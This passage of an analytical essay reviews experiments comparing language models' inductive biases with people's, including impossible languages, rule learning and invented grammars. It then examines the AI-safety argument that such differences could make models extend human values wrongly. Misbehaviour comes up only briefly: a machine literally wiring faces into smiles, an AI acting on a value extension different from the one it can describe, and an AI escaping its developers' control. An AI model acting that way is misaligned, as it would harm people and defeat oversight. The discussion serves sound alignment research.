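A modest difference in learning can become a large one when models write whole sentences. Suppose that a model of English picks an acceptable next word 99% of the time and a model of an altered language 97% of the time, and that one bad word ruins a sentence. The first model would get 90% of 10-word sentences right, and the second 74%. For 40-word sentences, the figures would be 67% and 30%. Choosing between two finished sentences is easier, because the model doesn't have to build on its own mistakes.

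Janarthan and colleagues propose that such failures could explain why these languages don't exist. Children learn from what adults say, so if adults could reliably produce only short sentences, children would hear few good examples of long ones and would learn the rules for them less well. The next generation would hear even fewer. Over generations the language would shrink or change into one easier to produce, even though any child could have learned the original from perfect examples. The networks in these experiments always had perfect examples, because a computer program altered the text without error.

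This claim places the obstacle in the chain of speakers, whereas Chomsky's places it in the mind of the individual learner. A network that learns an impossible language from a clean corpus is therefore no evidence against it. If the claim is right, small differences in perplexity could also matter more than they seem to. But the models in the study learned from altered English, not from each other. A direct test would train each model on the previous model's output and see whether the language survives.

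The explanation also requires people to have similar trouble producing these languages. Someya and colleagues cite work showing that memory limits shape how people produce language as well as how they understand it. Similar trouble is therefore plausible for languages that separate related words, even if a person's errors and a model's have different causes. It is less plausible for fully reversed English, which Kallini and colleagues also count as impossible. The 4-local entropy of reversed English is only 2% higher than that of ordinary English, so a loss of locality is unlikely to explain why nobody speaks it.

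## 2024 to 2026: biases that pretrained models take from human text

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. The models that people ask to act on human values have already been trained on trillions of words, and the bias they acquired from that text may differ greatly from the architectural bias measured in GPT-2. Human text is full of regularities that people find natural, so training on it might make a model generalize more as people do, or it might only make the model good at English.

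### Large models on impossible languages

Jia and colleagues trained much larger models on the altered versions of English from the 2024 experiments, using a 10-million-word version of BabyLM. The models were two versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion weights, and five of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The even-odd shuffle raised perplexity by 30% for GPT-2, 15% for the larger Llama model and 10% for the largest Qwen model. For word hop, the increases were 32%, 13% and 1%. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, a view closer to Chomsky's than to that of Kallini and colleagues.

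The comparison depends on whether GPT-2 started from random weights or from its public weights, which the paper doesn't make clear. It uses "from scratch" only for earlier studies and calls the training of the large models fine-tuning. If GPT-2 started from random weights, it had to learn both English and the alteration from 10 million words, while Llama and Qwen only had to learn the alteration. If it started from its public weights, it had still been trained on far less text. Jia and colleagues list a few billion tokens of pretraining for GPT-2, 9 trillion for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. Either way, the larger models had already learned much more English, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of prior learning.

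Someone who reads English fluently can learn to read mirror writing without learning a second language, and a pretrained model may treat reversed English similarly. This makes the experiment a poor test of Chomsky's claim about first languages. It is closer to Musso's experiment, in which German adults learned made-up grammar rules about as well as real ones.

The five Qwen models allow a cleaner test of size because they share a tokenizer and, by Jia and colleagues' figures, the same amount of pretraining. The even-odd shuffle raised perplexity by 13.3% at 0.5 billion weights, 12.1% at 7 billion, and 10.1% at 14 billion. The fixed shuffle raised it by about 22% in models up to 7 billion and by 17% at 14 billion. Size may therefore help somewhat at the top of the range, but a Qwen model only about four times as large as GPT-2 already shows most of the improvement over it.

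### The same results in log loss

Perplexity also makes the improvement look larger than it may be. On ordinary English, GPT-2 has a loss of 3.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token and the largest Qwen model has 0.90, so the same proportional increase adds much less to Qwen's loss. The table converts the published perplexities to losses, which the paper does not do. It gives the extra loss on each altered language and, in brackets, that increase as a share of the loss on the language's control.

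| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd shuffle | 0.26 (8%) | 0.14 (9%) | 0.10 (11%) |
| Fixed shuffle | 0.46 (15%) | 0.31 (21%) | 0.16 (17%) |
| Partial reverse | 0.09 (3%) | 0.07 (5%) | 0.03 (3%) |
| Word hop | 0.28 (9%) | 0.12 (8%) | 0.01 (1%) |

Every gap shrinks from left to right when measured in nats, but only the word hop gap shrinks as a share of the control's loss. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because the smallest Qwen model has a word hop gap of only 2% with a sixth as many weights as the larger Llama model.

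Differences between tokenizers limit both ways of reading the table. Loss per token, like perplexity, isn't comparable between models that split words differently. Using shares avoids this problem, because the altered text and its control use the same units. But the alterations are also made to tokens, so if one tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into three pieces and another keeps it whole, the same shuffle produces two different invented languages, and converting the losses can't correct for that.

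The Qwen perplexities also look too low. On a random shuffle of nine different tokens, even a predictor that knew the tokens but not their order would have an average loss of at least ln(362,880) / 9, or 1.42 nats, where 362,880 is the number of possible orders. This gives a minimum perplexity of 4.1, which rises to 8.3 for 20 tokens. All five Qwen models scored between 3.4 and 3.7 on the random shuffle. Very short sentences could produce such scores, but BabyLM includes books and encyclopedia articles, so its sentences can't all be very short. Something else is probably lowering the average, such as padding, the easily predicted filler tokens added to make sentences equally long. Padding would shrink every difference in nats but leave the shares unchanged, which is another reason to prefer the shares.

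Jia and colleagues explain their results by "semantic coherence". In their view, small models depend on grammar, while large ones use the meaning, which survives the alterations. But they count meaning as preserved whenever a fixed rule could restore the original sentence. By that standard, full reversal and the fixed shuffle are equally coherent. Information locality better explains why the larger Llama model had no trouble with full reversal and a great deal with the fixed shuffle.

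A convincing test of the effect of model size would require training small and large models from random weights on the same altered text with the same tokenizer. For now, the experiment shows that a model pretrained on a large amount of English can still learn several supposedly impossible variants of it. It doesn't show whether pretraining made the model's bias more or less human, because no person took the same test.

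### Short rules and long ones

In a 1961 experiment, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used objects with three two-valued features, such as shape, color and size. People had to learn which four of the eight possible objects belonged to a category. Such categories fall into six basic types, and *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) gives their order of difficulty for people as I < II < III = IV = V < VI. Type I depends on one feature, as in "all the black ones". Type II depends on a combination of two, as in "black triangles and white circles". Type VI depends on all three features for every object. It is the parity function, which is also hard for transformers to learn.

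In 2000 Feldman proposed, as a general principle behind such results, that concepts are harder for people to learn when their shortest logical formulas are longer. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether this holds for pretrained models that learn from examples in the prompt. They made up the word "bnik" and gave the model examples of its use. In one, Alice has 3 of the 10 apples, and the correct answer to whether she has "bnik of the apples" is no. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to answer a new question.

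Complexity here is the number of operators in the shortest formula for a concept. "Fewer than 5" needs one operator, and "between 5 and 10" needs three: two comparisons and an "and". As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, the largest model tested, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2-9B.

Wang and colleagues call this a simplicity bias similar to people's, but they tested no people and based the comparison on Feldman's result. The similarity is also unsurprising, because almost any learner that generalizes at all will do worse on complex rules when it has only 20 examples. A more informative test gives the learner a choice between a simple rule and a complex one that fit the examples equally well.

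Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested which rule GPT-4 follows when two rules fit the same examples. Their prompts contained strings of five to seven zeros and ones, each with a label. In the ambiguous prompts, every label matched both the first symbol and the majority of three other symbols. On a new string for which the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to copy the first symbol. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule, so its preference for copying was not simply a failure to detect the majority rule.

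A learner can arrive at this preference without starting out in favor of simplicity. For strings of five symbols, there are 5 copying rules and 10 of the more complex majority-of-three rules. A learner that considers the two kinds equally likely divides 50% evenly among the rules of each kind, so each copying rule gets 10% and each majority rule gets 5%. If the examples rule out all but one rule of each kind, the remaining copying rule is twice as likely as the remaining majority rule. For strings of seven symbols, there are 7 copying rules and 35 majority rules, so it is five times as likely.

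Deora and colleagues derive the same effect for sequences in which each symbol depends on the s symbols before it. For a sequence X of length T over V symbols,

log P(X | s) ≈ fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T

where "fit" is the log-probability of the sequence under the best-fitting rule of that kind. The second term is a penalty for flexibility. With three symbols and a sequence of length 300, it is 17 nats for s = 1 and 154 nats for s = 3. If both fit equally well, the simpler explanation wins easily. If the sequence really depends on three earlier symbols, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only with log T.

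Small transformers trained on a mixture of simple and complex sequences behaved as the formula predicts, but a transformer trained only on complex sequences used complex statistics even for simple ones. At least in this setting, the preference is a learned bias that depends on seeing both kinds of task. Human text surely contains both, which may be where GPT-4's preference comes from.

### Where people hesitate

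People also like simple rules, but they don't always commit to them. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of published psychology experiments for comparing models with people, includes the number game. Participants see a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of participants thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, reasoning that all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues think that people weigh the rule "odd numbers" against similarity, for instance to numbers in the teens and thirties.

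Only 11 people judged this item, so 18% is two people. Wu and colleagues picked it as an example of severe disagreement. It shows that the models can be more confident in a short rule than people are, but not how often this happens.

Much larger samples exist for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each show two to five pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red and all the others blue. That shape is also the rightmost one in the first two pairs, and the most common wrong answer was to color the rightmost shape red. The people who gave that answer had evidently settled on a rule that the third pair contradicts.

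LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the rules behind such errors in data from more than 1,700 people. They had a language model propose small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer a person had given. This reproduced about half of the wrong answers they analyzed. On the 400 training puzzles, the resulting programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself accounts for less than half of this reduction, since programs edited to reproduce correct answers also got 5% shorter.

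They then analyzed two open-weight models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, testing the latter at three levels of reasoning effort. The models' errors also came from shortened rules, especially when a model was less accurate. Using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape, was the most common error for people (45%) and for every model (43% to 64%). Classifiers given only the programs could barely distinguish human errors from those of the two most accurate configurations.

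Although people and models both tended to oversimplify, they had difficulty with different puzzles. People solved 59.9% on a single attempt, Qwen 80.6%, and GPT-OSS between 25.0% and 72.3% depending on its reasoning effort. Success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and a model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. However, three of the four configurations were GPT-OSS at different effort levels.

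People's partial rules also fit the first examples on the screen more often than the last (41% against 17%), which suggests that people worked through the examples in order and stopped early. Only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar pattern. LeGris and colleagues caution that a program can reproduce an answer without describing how anyone arrived at it. These models were also trained further after pretraining, so their biases don't come from human text alone.

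### Invented words and grammars

Experiments with invented languages allow a closer comparison, because people have taken many of the same tests. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three of these experiments with OpenAI's gpt-4o and o3-mini, putting the invented language in the prompt. The first used nine made-up nouns. Some formed the plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The learners then had to form the plurals of six new nouns. The table shows how often they used "-ka".

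| | 5 regular nouns, 4 exceptions | 3 regular nouns, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Share of plurals in the lessons with "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |

Adults used the ending "-ka" roughly as often as they had heard it. Children made it a rule when most nouns took it and largely dropped it when most did not. Ma and Xu classify o3-mini as similar to adults and gpt-4o as different. The sharp drop for gpt-4o looks more like the children's, but even with five regular nouns it used the ending in fewer than half of its answers. Whether a model is "human-like" therefore depends on whether it is compared with adults or children. Averages also hide individual differences, because some adults used "-ka" every time and others hardly ever, and o3-mini's runs split in a similar way.

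In the second experiment, sentences consisted of two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word. People quickly learned the order but had trouble learning which markers went with which content words. The models showed no such difference and did not improve over the test. o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, and in many runs its explanations described comparing the sentences with the examples instead of deriving a rule. In the third experiment, the learners got feedback on strings of letters from an easy grammar and a harder one. People and both models improved with practice and did better on the easy grammar.

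These results rest on few independent observations. In the first and third experiments, the 15 runs per condition were five repetitions of each of three sets of materials. Ma and Xu set gpt-4o to produce its most probable answer, so its repetitions would be nearly identical. The significance tests treat each run as a separate participant.

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, found a clearer difference. They taught people and models a made-up verb in active sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", then tested them on it in the passive. In the first experiment, the verb's subjects were white things and its objects were red things, which fit no English verb. In the second, the subjects were buildings and the objects were vehicles, which fit a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". Learners who know how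 English passives work can place the nouns correctly without knowing what "blork" means.

In each of the first two experiments, the 40 participants showed no reliable difference between active and passive sentences. All six kinds of model, which Wilson and Frank had fine-tuned on the active sentences, did worse on the passives. In a third experiment, the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, so the new verb "blork" could mean something like "sip". Several models then did as well on the passive as on the active, and Llama 3.2 did better on the passive. Wilson and Frank infer that the models extend a new verb by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people can also rely on grammatical form alone.

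The contrast is striking because the models had been trained on vastly more English than any participant had encountered. But the comparison is only with successful learners, because Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of 62 in the second, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion weights, and learned the verb through fine-tuning. Lampinen and Chaudhry found that models often generalize more flexibly from a prompt than from fine-tuning, so a larger model given "blork" in its prompt might well get the passive right.

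Language models do seem to learn a human word-order preference from reading human text. People who learn an invented language tend to place an adjective closer to the noun than a word like "these", even when they have never seen the two modifiers together. They may choose "cars green these" over "cars these green", although the second keeps the English order of the modifiers. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) tested models in a similar position by removing the relevant evidence from their training text. The models consistently preferred the same structure-based orders. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) compares models on artificial and natural languages to separate the two kinds of bias, and it also attributes word-order preferences to the training data.

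### How close models come overall

The rest of the CogGym collection gives a rough idea of how typical these mixed results are. It covers 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, and Wu and colleagues ran them on 50 models released by April 2026. For each experiment they computed R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. On text experiments the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.59, compared with an estimated 0.93 between two groups of people. Unreliable human data can't explain the whole gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, and Gemini's matched them with 0.62.

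Larger models match people's judgments more closely, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and fit on text among open-weight models. After accounting for size, a later release date did not predict a better fit. Larger models have usually been trained on more text, so this trend has the same confound as the results on impossible languages. It is still the best evidence that pretraining at scale moves a model's judgments toward people's.

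How closely pretrained models match people depends on what one compares. The models share people's preference for short rules and for some word orders, and they make similar kinds of mistakes. They differ from people in which problems are hard for them, and smaller models also differ in how they extend a new verb. Models' answers also vary less over repeated runs than answers do among people. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 38% and Claude Opus 10%. When the examples fit more than one answer, people tend to disagree, while a model can give the same answer every time.

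## 2008 to 2026: the argument from different biases to different values

Developers teach a model values largely through examples, such as answers that people approved or rejected. The examples come from situations that people have already thought about, and the model will later meet others. Several writers on AI safety expect it to handle some of those in ways people would not, because its inductive bias differs from theirs. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

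1. The examples fit more than one rule about what is valuable.
2. A learner's inductive bias decides which of these rules it adopts.
3. Models' inductive biases differ from people's.
4. Models will therefore extend values differently from people in new kinds of case.

These premises are not quite enough for the conclusion. The biases must also favor different rules about values, and those rules must lead to different verdicts on the new cases. GPT-2's bias toward text in which related words are close together, for example, has no obvious bearing on whether a white lie is acceptable.

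### How far verdicts could diverge

Most everyday examples of honest and dishonest behavior fit both rule A, which forbids stating falsehoods, and rule B, which forbids leaving people with false beliefs. A program that chooses which of a thousand true facts to show each voter follows rule A but can break rule B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adopts rule A with probability 0.8 and otherwise rule B, while a person independently adopts B with probability 0.8 and otherwise A. The probability that the model has A and the person has B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they hold different rules 68% of the time. If the rules give different verdicts in 5% of ordinary cases and 60% of new ones, the model's verdict differs from the person's in about 3% of ordinary cases and 41% of new ones.

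Two people who each adopt rule B with probability 0.8 also hold different rules 32% of the time, so the difference in bias accounts for only about 9 percentage points of the 41%. More data reduces disagreement. The last row of the table applies Bayes' rule after one example that favors rule B by a factor of 19, like the telling question about the zebras.

| | Hold different rules | Verdicts differ, ordinary cases | Verdicts differ, new cases |
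|---|---|---|---|
| Model and person | 68% | 3% | 41% |
| Two people | 32% | 2% | 19% |
| Model and person, after one telling example | 18% | 1% | 11% |

Ordinary cases are a poor test for such a difference. New cases are a better test, but someone has to think of them first. If a model and a person hold different rules, 20 ordinary cases will reveal no disagreement 36% of the time, while five new cases will reveal at least one disagreement 99% of the time.

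### What labeled examples leave open

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more capable machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that the objection assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

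In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the problem is not telling smiles from molecular smiley faces. Training photos of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit both a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them. Because the photos fit both concepts, which one a machine adopts depends on how it generalizes, and which one is correct depends on what its designers want.

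Yudkowsky supports this by counting concepts. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and a concept can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. The point is easier to see with pictures of 2 by 2 pixels. There are 16 of them, and so 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. After someone labels ten of the pictures, 2^6 = 64 concepts still fit the labels. For each of the six unlabeled pictures, 32 of these concepts include it and 32 don't, so a learner without a bias has learned nothing about those six.

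Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the count proves that a learner needs a bias. It doesn't prove that real networks have an unsuitable one, because they don't pick at random among the concepts that fit the training data. If they did, none could recognize a cat in a new photo. When a current language model is asked whether someone who wants people to be happy has a galaxy of molecular smiley faces in mind, it answers no. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, at least on this example, about what a machine could learn from human data, though a model that gives the right answer might not act on it.

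Another of Yudkowsky's examples has aged better. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Yudkowsky imagines using pictures from ancient Greece to teach a machine to tell living people from dead ones. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that matter in Schiavo's case did not affect the labels. No learner can recover them from the labels, so they have to come from the learner itself. But people have human biases and still disagreed bitterly about her case, so a learner with a human bias would not have settled it either.

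Yudkowsky adds that giving a powerful machine a perfect concept of a smile would still end badly, because it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a separate problem, because the designers would have asked for the wrong thing, and a machine with fully human biases could carry out the request just as literally.

### Values and mistakes

More examples can rule out some of the concepts that Yudkowsky counted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a case in which no amount of data helps. They considered a machine that infers what people value from what they do. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to infer two things at once: a reward function R, which says how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions, errors included. Together they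 must produce the person's policy π, a full account of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation. The table gives four for someone who keeps smoking and regrets it.

| Pair | What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Health and some pleasure | Plans ahead but gives in to cravings |
| (−p, −R) | The exact opposite | Plans in the same way, but toward the reverse of what they value |
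| Greedy planner | Doing precisely what they do | Always takes the action they value most at that moment |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Would do the same whatever they valued |

All four pairs predict every cigarette smoked and every expression of regret. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that behavior.

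Scientists usually handle such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A short program can compute the behavior from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the values, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behavior. Another short program can build either of the last two pairs in the table from the behavior, so those two are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible pair. If these add three bits, and each bit halves a pair's starting probability, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the sensible pair. Further observation doesn't change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behavior.

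The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible pair the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex than the greedy and indifferent ones. The sensible pair has to specify the size of every human error, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for wine or for chocolate. If this argument is right, a preference for simplicity favors the useless pairs over the sensible one.

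*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that make all the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But the choice between two such theories of a person's preferences matters, because a machine will act on it. A helper that accepted the first row of the table would offer the smoker help with quitting, while one that accepted the second might offer cigarettes.

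Yet people judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. This is a direct reason to think human biases about values are special. Experiments with in-context learning suggest that models share the human preference for short rules, but by this argument that preference would not be enough for them to infer people's values.

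A language model can learn which row of the table people would choose, because human text is full of judgments such as "she wants to quit but can't" and the model learns to predict them. The theorem still applies, because writing is behavior too and nothing in the text can prove that the judgments are correct. Someone therefore has to make an assumption about human rationality. The proof doesn't establish how hard that is, and a developer can do it by training the model to act on such judgments.

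### Inferring one value from another

Values also constrain each other. People care about far more outcomes than their actions reveal, which De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Few people have had a chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can predict this about a stranger because a scorpion threatens other things people value, such as their health.

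De Font-Reaulx calculates the value V of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. For a single other outcome x, the formula simplifies to

V(o) = r(o) + [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. The second term is then −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, the vaccination is worth 5. An AI that knew the other numbers could predict this without having seen her choose a vaccine.

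This is a good reply to the claim that human values are an unconnected list. It also covers unprecedented catastrophes, which would obviously destroy things people are known to value. But it works only for values that derive from other values. The formula takes r(o) as given, and hard new cases are often about r(o) itself. For example, nobody can use what people think about health to calculate whether Schiavo's continued life had value in itself.

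The reply also assumes that people pursue their values more or less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann would count that as one of the assumptions that observation can't supply. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief. If someone smokes only because they think it is harmless, whether the AI gives them cigarettes depends on how it extends their values.

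### When the favored rule is the wrong one

A neural network is always biased toward some rules over others. Paul Christiano (2020) argues in *Learning the prior* that these biases are strange. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a network's prior as, in some sense, what the model would predict before it learns from the training data. Christiano says this depends on technical details, such as whether training favors small weights or whatever solution is easiest to find, and that the result is far from what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data. This difference matters most when new questions differ in kind from those in the training data.

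Christiano's proposed remedy is to let people do the generalizing:

1. Search for a text Z of background assumptions, such as rules of thumb and estimates.
2. Have people judge how plausible Z is in itself, and what answer y they would give to each question x if Z were true.
3. Choose the Z with the highest value of log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum covers past questions with known answers.
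4. Have people use that Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and train a network to predict their answers to the rest.

Suppose people give one text a plausibility of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. The first leads them to assign a probability of 0.6 to each correct past answer, and the second leads them to assign 0.7. The first text has the higher log score after 10 past questions (−7.4 against −10.5), but the second has the higher score after 100 (−42.6 against −53.4). This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, except that both the starting odds and the predictions come from people. The network only has to imitate them on questions like those in its sample, so its own bias has much less influence on the result.

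Christiano did not claim to know this would work. The search for a good text may be far harder than ordinary training. A text that held everything a strong model knows would also be too long for people to read, so they would need other AI systems to help them use it. The examples are also forecasts, which events eventually confirm or refute. Moral verdicts have no such check, so for values the method can at best reproduce what people would say.

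All of this concerns data that leave several rules open. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training could go wrong even if the data pick out the right values uniquely. They use a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks generalize. It compares a simple but slightly inaccurate solution with a complex and accurate one. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

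log odds for the simple solution ≈ (complexity gap) × log n − (loss gap) × n

Suppose a simple rule about values gets one example in a thousand wrong, and each error adds 1 nat of loss, so its average loss is 0.001 higher than an accurate rule's. Suppose also that its complexity is 50 lower on the theory's scale. After 100,000 examples, the log odds are 576 − 100 = 476, strongly in favor of the simple rule. After a million, they are 691 − 1,000 = −309, in favor of the accurate one. The switch comes at about 670,000 examples, or about 7.9 million if the exceptions are ten times rarer. A learner is therefore most likely to miss the rare exceptions in a value system, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that human values contain many.

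The result holds for Bayesian inference, but actual training may not follow it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers behaved similarly, approaching a simple solution before settling on a complex one. But a bias toward simplicity often helps a learner generalize, and in this experiment the simple solution generalized while the complex one had memorized its training tasks.

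People also prefer simple rules. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues can therefore make their case without claiming that models' biases differ from people's, but they still have to explain how people came to have values too complex for a learner that prefers simple rules and learns from examples. Either people find different things simple than models do, or they don't get all their values from examples.

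### What people and networks have in common

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think that human values come mostly from learning that resembles a neural network's. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research center where Turner worked, describes their theory, in which values are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. When a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward system, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Many such events build up a lasting tendency to seek out friends.

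In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope compared how the brain learns with how developers train language models. He said the brain learns mainly by predicting its next sensory inputs, with some learning from rewards on top, which he likened to pretraining followed by a relatively small amount of fine-tuning. He concluded that the best way to align AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, through the same process as people. He compared this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph would be more exact, but a painted copy also reproduces things nobody thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes.

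If Pope is right, models' biases about values may be fairly close to people's. But "prediction plus some reward" describes a very large family of learners, and learners that share a general method can still have different biases. In the 2020 experiments on English questions, for example, two similar recurrent designs could learn opposite rules.

Pope himself lists differences between humans and language models. Infants probably pay extra attention to faces, the brain's layout makes some computations easier than others, and genes shape what each person finds rewarding. He also describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated. After an injection that imitated severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer. All their experience of it had been bad, so a learner that relied only on past rewards would have stayed away.

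Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes that gives such built-in machinery a central role. In this theory, the brain consists of a learning system, which starts out rather like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering system, which supplies its goals and rewards. Language models have no inherited steering system. They get their rewards from developers, who know little about how the human steering system works. On this account, a network could learn exactly as the human cortex does and still end up with different values.

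*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers a more hopeful possibility for models trained on text. It proposes that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, which people learn mostly from language and only later connect to rewards. If so, a language model would have access to much the same material. By its own account, the essay goes well beyond the science and is probably wrong in many details, but the idea fits the finding that larger pretrained models come closer to people's average judgments.

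### What the language experiments contribute

The experiments on impossible languages are weak evidence that models' biases about values differ from people's. Most of them measured bias that comes from a network's architecture, but the argument is about the bias that the models advising people acquired in training. Most also measured how quickly a network learns a single rule, while the argument depends on which rule a learner adopts when several fit.

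The architectural biases they found don't translate into moral ones in any obvious way either. Transformers have difficulty with highly sensitive functions such as parity, but few moral rules are that sensitive. A rule that depends only on whether someone consented, for example, has a sensitivity of 1.

The experiments on ambiguous data are more useful, because they support the premise that bias decides between rules. They also show that data can override a bias, since a very small share of examples that distinguished the rules could change which cue a pretrained model relied on. If values behave similarly, a modest number of such examples could correct a model's bias wherever developers know which ones to include. The danger would then be limited to distinctions that nobody has thought of.

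### Disagreement among people

The premise that models' biases differ from people's also presupposes that people share the same biases. Armstrong and Mindermann list evidence against this. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change how people describe their values.

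A model could therefore differ from the average person and still extend values as many people do. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because human verdicts vary only within limits. In the size estimate, two people disagree on 19% of new cases, while a model and a person disagree on 41%. The argument depends on whether models' verdicts fall outside the range of human ones, which a comparison with the average person can't show.

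### When a different extension matters

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the values of Anthropic's model Claude, sees much of philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments starts with intuitions about familiar cases and principles that roughly fit them, then revises both until they agree. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people may still want an AI to do it their way, even though they can't fully describe it.

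Here the argument depends on whether moral questions have answers that any good reasoner would eventually reach. If they do, learners with different biases should converge on those answers, much as they would in mathematics. But greater intelligence won't remove the differences between learners' values if the answers depend on accidents of human psychology. Carlsmith leaves both possibilities open but finds it plausible that at least part of ethics depends on such accidents. People might also extend their values in different ways no matter how long they reflected, so a developer has to decide whose way of reasoning a model should follow.

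Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to reason as people do from the disposition to do so. A very capable AI would be able to describe how people extend the concept of honesty, just as current models can recognize that nobody wanted molecular smiley faces. Making it reason that way when it acts is harder. This weakens the reply to Yudkowsky that a capable AI would understand what people mean, since a model can correctly describe how people extend a value and still act on a different extension.

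Carlsmith also thinks most differences would do limited damage. An AI might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and extend it in a slightly inhuman way, but still be honest in the cases that matter. It doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize that it should not kill everyone or escape from its developers' control. Borderline cases also often matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but they probably don't care much about it either. An AI can also often ask when it is unsure.

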